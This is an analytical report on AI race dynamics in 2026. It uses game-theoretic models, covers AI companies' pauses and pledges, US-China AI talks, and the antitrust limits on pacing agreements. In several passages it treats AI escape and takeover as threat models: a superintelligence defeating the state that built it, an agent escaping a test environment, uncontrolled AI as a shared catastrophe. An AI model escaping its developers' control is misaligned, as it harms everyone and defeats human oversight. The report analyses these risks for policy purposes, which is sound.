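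Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their endorsements differed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and pledged to admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. This would leave companies free to race internally, which makes pacing hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the Anthropic chief executive's whole plan.

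Altman's pledge is the clearest example of one company matching another in 2026. It fits the theory well, because evaluators in both companies would shorten the time in which either could race unnoticed. Altman also gave up little by making it, because evaluators don't slow a company down unless someone has set a pace for them to check.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the others. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had voluntarily delayed a model, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026). He may think the danger is small, or that each company already has enough reason to avoid it. But Meta also has less to gain from a common limit than the leaders do. Alberto wrote in September, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated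 the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. A common limit could make catching up even harder.

Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down "without some assurance" that the others won't take advantage. That situation is closer to a stag hunt, because in a one-off prisoner's dilemma such an assurance wouldn't give a company a reason to slow down.

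### Restraint before an accident

At the end of November, Anthropic announced a delay that it said was unrelated to an accident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's second essay on pacing, in which he writes that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft.

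The delay did not depend on any rival. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research runs continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

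Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, finishing six weeks late would lower a developer's chance of winning the main prize by about 2.3 percentage points if it were otherwise even with two rivals. That disadvantage is real but not crippling, and Anthropic may lose less than six weeks if the staff it has moved or the smaller runs save time later.

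Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay as news on 30 November, but the company had already disclosed it in October in its S-1, the document American companies file before selling shares to the public. The S-1 gives some reason to believe in the delay, as Tech Trenches concedes, because a false statement in it could have legal consequences.

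Anthropic may have given up more in an earlier decision. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that it had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. This estimate is also Anthropic's own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says more generally that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has little choice.

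Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. We should expect this gap from a company that loses less by slowing down with its rivals than alone, but also from one that wants to look careful without giving up much while it waits for a law that may never pass.

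OpenAI's response in November was mostly about measurement and limits. It published figures on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, had improved in pretraining. It asked other companies to do the same and proposed using the measure to track the pace of development, according to thezvi. OpenAI published its figures before any other company had agreed to do so. If such figures are honest and prompt, they shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans. UA.News does not report any delay by OpenAI comparable to Anthropic's.

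### Private reasons to hold back

Anthropic's S-1 describes a shared danger much like the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the filing's warning that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could hurt the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models weren't involved. A profit-seeking company that believes this has a reason to want careful rivals and some reason to be careful itself. But companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so readers can't tell from the warning how much weight Anthropic gives it.

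Liability could have a similar effect. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic expects it could be sued over harm its models cause. The risk of lawsuits gives a company a reason to prevent accidents with its own models, but no reason to slow down when a rival does.

The S-1 also contains reasons for Anthropic to hurry. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the business plan as centered on getting AI to improve itself, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. On this reading, the company will admit evaluators even if its rivals don't, but otherwise wants pacing to apply to the whole industry. The six-week delay is a modest exception.

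Caution can also help a company recruit. In his November essay, Amodei says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then often become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competing for staff makes companies more careful in some ways, even though they also face pressure to move fast to win customers. But the evidence comes from Amodei, who has the most to gain from this account, and thezvi suspects that candidates sometimes name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The incentive is also stronger for practices that applicants can see than for slow and expensive ones.

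Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A limit that slowed all companies equally would preserve the leader's advantage, and may have the same effect as an agreement between sellers not to compete. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, by contrast, the leader waits and lets its rival catch up, which Amodei has not offered to do.

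Investors' reactions don't settle whether restraint pays. AI stocks fell in the week after the September essay, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. If the delay was voluntary, it may have been an expensive form of restraint, but a company might also postpone a listing because investors are nervous. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in a listing. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the day it announced the six-week delay. A stock index was also adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, though they don't seem to have considered it very costly.

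### Which model fits?

Almost every model fits something that companies did in 2026. The table lists what companies would do if each model were right and what some of them did.

| If developers face | They would | Conduct that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Stop for accidents that hurt themselves, and see no need for a common rule | OpenAI's pauses; Zuckerberg's dissent |
| A prisoner's dilemma | Ask for a rule that binds everyone, and hold back little until there is one | Anthropic's 14 days alone, but 60 to 90 for all |
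| A stag hunt, or the middle range of hazard | Match each other's restraint, and let rivals check | Altman's pledge on evaluators; OpenAI's perplexity figures |
| A hazard so high that only pacing survives | Slow down alone while in the lead | Anthropic's six-week delay |

The evidence for a stag hunt seems to me the most interesting, because a company in Deadlock would have no use for a rival's evaluators. But companies may have many reasons for saying they want a common rule, and the moves that rivals matched were among those that required the least sacrifice. Larger sacrifices mostly followed accidents or came from a single company.

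None of this can prove one model right, because different payoffs can lead to the same conduct. Anthropic might have delayed its training because it thought the shared danger was very high, because it feared that thieves would take its most valuable asset, or because its managers care about people outside the company. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have only the first motive. Nobody has measured the hazard, the growth a company gives up by slowing down, or how fast safety is improving, and the companies probably disagree about all three.

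We also don't know how fast the companies would have gone otherwise, so a pause of a few weeks could be the start of lasting restraint or an ordinary delay presented as restraint. UA.News quotes Amodei himself as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

A better test would be a case where evaluators confirmed that a rival had sped up while the leader was waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader in the middle range would start racing again, while one facing a higher hazard would keep waiting for a time, even as its lead shrank.

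## What changes when the players are states?

A company that loses the AI race loses sales and perhaps its business, while a government may fear that losing would end its country's independence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side may misjudge the other's strength, and a state that thinks it is about to fall behind for good may act rashly in a crisis.

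States also have tools that companies lack. A government can pass laws that bind all its companies, and it can try to slow foreign ones with export controls, sabotage or, in the extreme, force. But no court can force the United States and China to follow a common rule, so any such rule has to be an agreement that each keeps because it wants to or because it fears how the other would respond if it didn't.

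### Companies as instruments and lobbyists

When states are the players, they compete partly through their companies. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first, which would have made American developers instruments of their government.

Companies also shape what their governments want. Rendall and colleagues report that the technology industry does much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of a race with China. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats. But companies can also profit from helping a rival state. Nvidia sells chips to China, and Washington has at times loosened export controls to allow this.

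Treating the United States as a single player is therefore a simplification. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes divisions within the Trump administration over its latest chip curbs. Roussel and colleagues, who model a race between two states, acknowledge that a ruling party faces an election every four years and may choose what benefits the party in the short term.

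Restraint among one country's companies can look like a loss to that country. Suppose American developers are 12 months ahead of Chinese ones and all agree to spend an extra six months on safety. No American company falls behind another, so they have solved the collective action problem among themselves. But if the Chinese companies carry on, the American lead shrinks to six months.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead partly so that it could "cash in" some of its lead for safety. On this view, using those six months for safety is one purpose of the lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current administration would use its lead that way, since it has said it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

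### One belief, three games

Suppose two equally strong states can each race to superintelligence or hold back. If one gets there first and stays in control, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 4. A state that races alone always wins, and two racing states each win half the time. The winner may lose control, in which case both states get −10. The table shows one state's expected payoff as the chance of losing control changes.

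| Chance that the winner loses control | Both hold back | Both race | It races alone | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 4.25 | 9 | −0.5 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| 40% | 4 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| 60% | 4 | −4 | −2 | −6 |

The states are in Deadlock at 5 percent, in a prisoner's dilemma at 20 percent, and in a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, at 40 and 60 percent. The game changes at about 7 percent and again at 30 percent, although neither state's ambitions change.

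Two governments can also disagree about which game they are in. If American officials put the chance at 20 percent and Chinese officials at 40, the United States will race whatever China does. China would prefer that both hold back, but it will race if it knows what the Americans believe.

The race between states is usually described as a prisoner's dilemma. A model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, an American research institute, starts from that dilemma, but it becomes a coordination game once the harm from losing control of AI outweighs the advantage of being first. People who call the race a prisoner's dilemma are therefore implicitly claiming that the harm does not outweigh the advantage.

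### Security or power?

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is a trust dilemma. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed country. The second is that states understand this and care above all about survival.

Katzke and Futerman then describe three dangers. A state that expects its rival to gain such an advantage has reason to attack the rival's data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping the war stays limited. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it. Even if the system obeys, the few people who control it would have overwhelming power over their own country, which could end a democracy.

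The assumption that states care mainly about survival lowers the risk needed to make the game a trust dilemma. In the table above, states gain a lot from dominance because winning is worth 10 and mutual restraint only 4. For a state that only wants to be safe, both are worth 4. At a 5 percent chance of losing control, racing alone would bring it 3.3, less than the 4 from mutual restraint. Any risk therefore makes the game a trust dilemma for such states, whereas for the power-seeking states in the table the risk must reach 30 percent.

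Advocates of racing usually say their aim is defensive. But in 2024 Anthropic's chief executive wrote of using AI for "robust military superiority", and a rival can't easily tell whether a state wants superiority for safety or for its own sake. The third danger also depends on whose payoff counts as the state's. Citizens would lose if their leaders became all-powerful, but the leaders might count that power among the gains from winning.

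The threat of war is uncertain too. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They add that this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure that protects a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, states have less reason to race and the danger of a preventive war is smaller.

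#### How much trust is enough?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that imperfect methods would be good enough for states to check each other's restraint, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. Their payoff table supports this. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same.

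But their own worked example is much more demanding. They imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. The United States considers loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China was holding back too. Confidence in its own engineers makes an agreement harder to keep, because if it put its chance of losing control at 1 percent, it would have to be more than 99 percent sure of China.

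If the American project also had a 15 percent chance of provoking an equally bad war, the total risk of building would rise to 23.5 percent. That exceeds the 20 percent risk from China, so the United States would hold back.

Inspections can also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman therefore think controls on military AI in general would fail, since it is hard to tell apart from civilian AI and will be used everywhere. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence, which they expect to need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make widely available hardware sufficient in the long run.

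### When would a state pause out of self-interest?

Roussel and colleagues examine when a state would pause out of self-interest alone. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and a state that races and wins faces a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Each state's choice depends on the capability gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, and technological uncertainty.

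A safe victory is worth 1. In the harshest version, where the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If *C* is 2, the gap between defeat and catastrophe is twice the gap between victory and defeat. The table applies their formulas to several situations and shows how large *C* has to be before a state pauses.

| | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
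|---|---|---|
| Two level states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level, with twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Level, with a winner's advantage of 0.7 instead of 1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| State with a clear lead | 0 | 1.4 |
| Its lagging rival | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two evenly matched states race if *C* is below 1.6, a situation Roussel and colleagues call the world of Preemption. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to, which is the world of Trust. If *C* is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which is Safe Harmony. A government that thinks loss of control could mean human extinction might well put *C* above 8.9.

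The last two rows allow for a fourth world, Subversion. The leader there would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. At a *C* of 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. This lowers the leader's chance of winning to 62 percent, but it also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 6 percent.

Export controls widen the gap between states, which makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. If *C* were 3, two evenly matched states could agree to pause, but a state that had fallen far behind would race even if the leader stopped.

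The model understates the downsides of a moratorium. In it, a pause by both states removes all danger, each remains as likely to win as before, and neither loses any benefits. Mutual restraint is therefore always better for both than a race, and the states can never be in Deadlock. The model's "uncertainty" is also narrower than the name suggests, because somebody always builds superintelligence. Uncertainty only makes a lead less decisive, much like low decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' work.

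The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This objection applies to pausing alone, and the model supports it in the Trust world. Roussel and colleagues admit that the prospects for a moratorium currently look limited, but they think these are improving because experts, voters and governments increasingly fear losing control. Their evidence from governments is less convincing because it consists largely of steps taken in 2023 and 2024, including an executive order by President Biden that his successor has since revoked.

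### Racing towards a shared disaster

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches the much gloomier conclusion that a worse catastrophe doesn't make states any more careful. In the paper, either of two states can deploy artificial general intelligence first. The winner takes the whole prize, but both suffer equally if the system escapes control.

Say the prize is worth 20, deployment costs 10, and there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that costs each state 100. A state that deploys first can expect

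0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14.

A state can expect −20 if its rival deploys first and −14 if it deploys first itself. Going first is better by 6 points, even though it is worse than if nobody had built the system. If the disaster were ten times as bad, going first would bring −194 and going second −200. The difference would still be 6, because the expected loss from the disaster is the same whoever goes first.

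With the original numbers, a state would rather go first than second whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but the expected gain from deploying exceeds the expected loss only when the prize is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this range by raising the upper limit while leaving the lower one unchanged. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so fear of a worse war does deter it from striking.

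The cancellation also occurs in the table of three games. Even at a 60 percent chance of losing control, a state whose rival races gets −4 from racing and −6 from holding back. But in the same row, mutual restraint brings 4. Tan's states would likewise do better if both waited, getting 0 rather than −14. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival is about to deploy, so the result applies after trust has failed and doesn't show that two states that could trust each other would race. Tan expects a state to put safety first while it can verify that its rival is far from ready, and to be tempted to rush again once the rival gets close.

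In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state can find it worthwhile to pause against a racing rival because it may still win, and would then win safely. Its restraint lowers the total risk, so the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out when the state compares pausing with racing. The two models therefore differ on whether one state's caution makes the world any safer when the other is racing.

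States can have a stronger incentive to race when each doubts the other's competence. Suppose each state thinks its own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 70 percent chance. In Tan's example, the advantage of going first rises from 6 to 28, and it now grows with the size of the disaster. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium". The states that most fear a catastrophe then hurry the most, even though two rivals can't both be right about whose system is safer.

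### Can talk of a race start one?

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing yet. It could make cooperation on safety harder and push states into a race, much as telling two players in a stag hunt that they are in a race can start one.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in 2026, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Rendall and colleagues agree that China doesn't obviously talk or behave as if it were racing, at least in public, and point out that neither country has guarded its AI as closely as the nuclear powers guarded their bombs. They fear that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

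The reply is that a rival may be racing whether or not anyone talks about it. The American Enterprise Institute cites Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion to reach superintelligence. One company's plan doesn't show what the Chinese state has decided, but a government could hardly ignore it. There would be even less evidence of a secret programme.

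At a 40 percent chance of losing control, a false alarm that sets off a race lowers each state's payoff from 4 to −1, a loss of 5 points. A state that trusts a rival that is really racing gets −4 instead of the −1 it would get by racing too, a loss of 3 points. Because the false alarm causes the larger loss in this example, an official should want fairly good evidence before announcing that a race has begun.

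### States without leading developers

Tan compares the race with the choice of a "social planner", who would deploy only if the prize were worth at least 62.5 in the example above. But this planner counts only the losses of the two racing states. If a disaster also caused a loss of 300 to the rest of the world, a planner who counted that loss would deploy only if the prize were worth at least 137.5. In this report's terms, Tan's benchmark is the players' joint optimum, not the social optimum.

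Other countries don't all want the same thing. Suppose a poor country gets 4 today, would get 6 from the medicines and cheap services that a safe superintelligence brings, and would lose 10 in a disaster like everyone else. If the chance of losing control is 10 percent, it expects 4.4 from a race, so it prefers a race to none. At that risk, the two powers in the earlier table are in a prisoner's dilemma and would both gain by agreeing to stop, but their agreement would hurt the poor country. Another country that expects to end up dependent on the winner, and values that outcome at 2, would get only 0.8 on average from the race and would welcome the agreement.

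In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in America, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using these chips in foreign data centres, but it has already made local companies' plans depend on decisions in Washington. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, has the most to fear. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

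### What the United States and China have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments said the next exchange would take place by the end of November.

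On 10 November, before leaving for China, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the purpose of the US-China AI dialogue. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, and to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences.

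Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). According to the Chinese account of the meeting, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times saw no major breakthrough. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

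These aims don't include a limit on the pace of development or inspections to check one, so the dialogue can't yet give either state much reason to believe the other is holding back. Even so, an incident channel may keep one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack, and shared testing methods could bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, however, Washington had announced its new chip rules, and China had threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, with the chip dispute still unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

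## When does an agreement to slow down serve the public, and when does it serve the companies?

The United States and China could legally agree to slow AI development, but no court could enforce the agreement. If companies made such an agreement, a court might punish them for it. Agreements between rivals to hold back are suspect under competition law for the same reason that sellers may not agree to end a price war, which is that the rivals may gain at their customers' expense.

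### What competition law forbids

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade or commerce". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts mostly ask whether a restraint is unreasonable. However, they condemn price-fixing between competitors without weighing its benefits. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict or distort competition.

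*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) concentrates on European law because it reaches any foreign company with customers in the EU. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or $5 billion for a company with yearly sales of $50 billion, and private lawsuits can cost even more. Hua and Belfield add that legal uncertainty alone may deter companies from cooperating.

Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, and it must give consumers a fair share of the benefit. It must restrict competition no more than necessary and leave a substantial part of the market open to competition. The consumer condition matters most for AI safety because many of the people an accident would hurt aren't customers.

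Suppose three developers each plan to spend $10 billion on a new generation of models. Because all three will release new models, none expects to win customers or raise its prices. The new models would be worth $40 billion more to customers than the old ones, but they could also cause an accident that would cost outsiders $1 trillion. The developers agree to skip this generation. The table shows how much each group gains or loses, in billions of dollars, depending on how much the agreement lowers the chance of the accident.

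| Fall in the chance of an accident | Developers | Customers | Outsiders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +30 | −40 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.5 percentage points | +30 | −40 | +5 | −5 |
| 1 percentage point | +30 | −40 | +10 | 0 |
| 3 percentage points | +30 | −40 | +30 | +20 |

If the agreement does not reduce risk, it is only a cartel. If it reduces risk by 3 points, it is both a cartel and a safety measure, because the developers still save $30 billion at their customers' expense but the public as a whole gains. The developers want the agreement in every row, so their support is not evidence of how great the danger is. A court that considered only customers would forbid the agreement in every row.

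### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In a Dutch poultry case, an authority applied the consumer test to an agreement meant to help chickens rather than consumers. Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors had planned a new welfare standard, which they called the Chicken of Tomorrow. The birds would live for 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square metre instead of 21. The supermarkets, which sold 95 percent of the chicken meat that Dutch consumers bought, would stop selling chicken that didn't meet the standard.

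The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) announced in January 2015 that the plan restricted competition. To decide whether the plan qualified for the exemption, according to *Valuing Sustainability?* (van der Veer, 2015), the authority asked more than 1,600 consumers to choose between imaginary chicken products that differed in price and in how the birds had lived. It estimated from their choices that consumers would pay an extra 82 cents per kilo for the new standard, mostly for the sake of the animals. The standard would cost them an extra €1.46 per kilo, leaving them 64 cents worse off, so the plan did not qualify.

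The authority assumed that consumers would pay the whole extra cost. If farmers and supermarkets had absorbed more than 44 percent of it, consumers would have benefited overall.

ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* compares the harm to consumers with the benefits to consumers, so the chickens' welfare counted only as far as shoppers would pay for it. Anyone who thought better lives for the chickens were worth another 64 cents per kilo, on top of what shoppers would pay, would have reached the opposite verdict.

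People may also want different things as shoppers and as citizens. In a survey that the environmental group Natuur & Milieu commissioned after the decision, 65 percent of the Dutch supported the agreement and 52 percent thought sustainability and animal welfare should matter more than low prices (NL Times' *Survey* (2015)). The group wanted the plan to go ahead, and respondents could agree without paying anything. But the survey results don't have to conflict with what shoppers would pay. One shopper's purchase hardly changes how chickens live, so somebody might refuse to pay €1.46 alone and still favour a rule under which everyone pays. Shoppers can have a collective action problem too, and asking what each would pay at the till may miss it.

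#### Was the agreement necessary?

The supermarkets said none of them wanted to be first to switch and lose customers to the others. The authority didn't accept this, because supermarkets had for years sold chicken that was more sustainable. Van der Veer, an economist at a consultancy, found this reasoning unconvincing because organic chicken appeals to people who care less about price, while most of the chicken sold was the cheapest kind, on which supermarkets competed fiercely. An AI developer could similarly argue that selling a specially tested model to banks doesn't prove it could delay its main product alone without losing customers.

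Later events supported the authority's decision. ACM's 2020 follow-up, *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable*, found that virtually all the chicken on sale came from birds kept in better conditions than the plan would have required. Independent welfare labels had played a large part, and the market share of labelled chicken had almost doubled between 2014 and 2018. The authority was assessing its own decision, and nobody knows what the supermarkets would have done under the agreement. Still, the fear of going first evidently held them back less than they had claimed.

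The comparison with AI is weakest for the most serious risks. Shoppers can read a label, but few customers can judge the chance that an AI system will escape its developer's control. Van der Veer warned that a test based on willingness to pay could allow agreements about well-known problems and forbid equally worthwhile ones about problems that consumers don't notice. The Dutch authority could also revisit its decision after five years and correct any error, but a later review could not undo the harm if an authority blocked an AI safety agreement and an irreversible accident followed.

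The European Commission has since issued new guidelines that leave room for sustainability agreements, according to *Estimation of (Consumer) Sustainability Benefits from Horizontal Agreements* (Bartels, Inderst and Wentzien, 2024). The guidelines suggest measuring what consumers would pay for "nonuse value", the value people place on something they don't use themselves. By that measure, a customer's concern for bystanders would count in favour of an AI agreement, but the bystanders' own losses still wouldn't be counted directly.

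### From incident reports to limits on research

Hua and Belfield examine fourteen ways for AI companies to cooperate, and conclude that these should avoid serious problems with competition law if they are carefully structured. Some are everyday measures, such as exchanging information and setting standards. Others are meant for much more advanced AI. Under a Windfall Clause, companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Under its Assist Clause, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence. Hua and Belfield acknowledge that this could effectively shut a company down. They aim to reconcile cooperation on safety with competition law, and don't weigh how much the law hinders AI safety against how much it helps.

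Exchanging incident reports carries the least legal risk. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal commentary from October 2026, suggests that AI companies could share model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and incident reports in much the same way. A report on how an AI agent escaped from a test environment would fit this description, but including the next model's release date would reveal a business plan.

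Shared test standards are riskier, because the companies that set a threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article from July 2026, makes this point and also discusses Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses Anthropic's Mythos model to find security holes in critical infrastructure. Only members could use the model. This restriction keeps it away from attackers, but also gives members an advantage over other companies. One commentator had argued in April that the arrangement might breach the Sherman Act.

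Companies can also agree not to exceed a common standard. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required (Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*). Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns that AI companies could face similar charges if they agreed not to introduce safety measures. In such cases, competition law protects the public from an agreement to keep standards low.

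Agreements to delay releases or limit research are the riskiest. Any company may postpone its own model, but companies compete partly on release dates, and an agreement about them limits what customers can buy. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's briefing, says that opponents could describe coordinated slowing as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A US statute that encourages cooperative research offers only partial protection, presumably because these companies would be agreeing to do less research.

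The legal risk therefore rises with an agreement's power to slow a race. Incident reports don't slow anyone down, and in Gan's model of three developers, a common limit on capability research lowered the chance of catastrophe much more than requiring more safety research did. Monitoring raises the same difficulty. Rivals in Fudenberg and Koh's model can sustain restraint because each would notice if the other sped up, and members of a price cartel likewise need to notice when one of them offers a secret discount. An outside evaluator could reduce the problem by confirming each company's compliance without revealing its plans to the others.

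### The dispute over antitrust relief

In his September 2026 essay on pacing, Anthropic's chief executive asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). How narrow the waiver would be depends on what the companies would discuss. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says it would let competing companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them slow down together. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety, and said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for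 several weeks. He and Anthropic's chief executive may disagree less than it seems, because talking about safety is very different from agreeing to limit the pace of development.

#### The charge that pacing protects incumbents

Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who think government intervention could mainly protect incumbent companies and their profits, citing Cory Doctorow's book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* and an essay by the investor Ben Horowitz. In a July interview about open models, which anyone can download and run, Horowitz called them critical for security, innovation and competition and discussed what would happen if a few leading developers dominated AI (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Ben Horowitz*).

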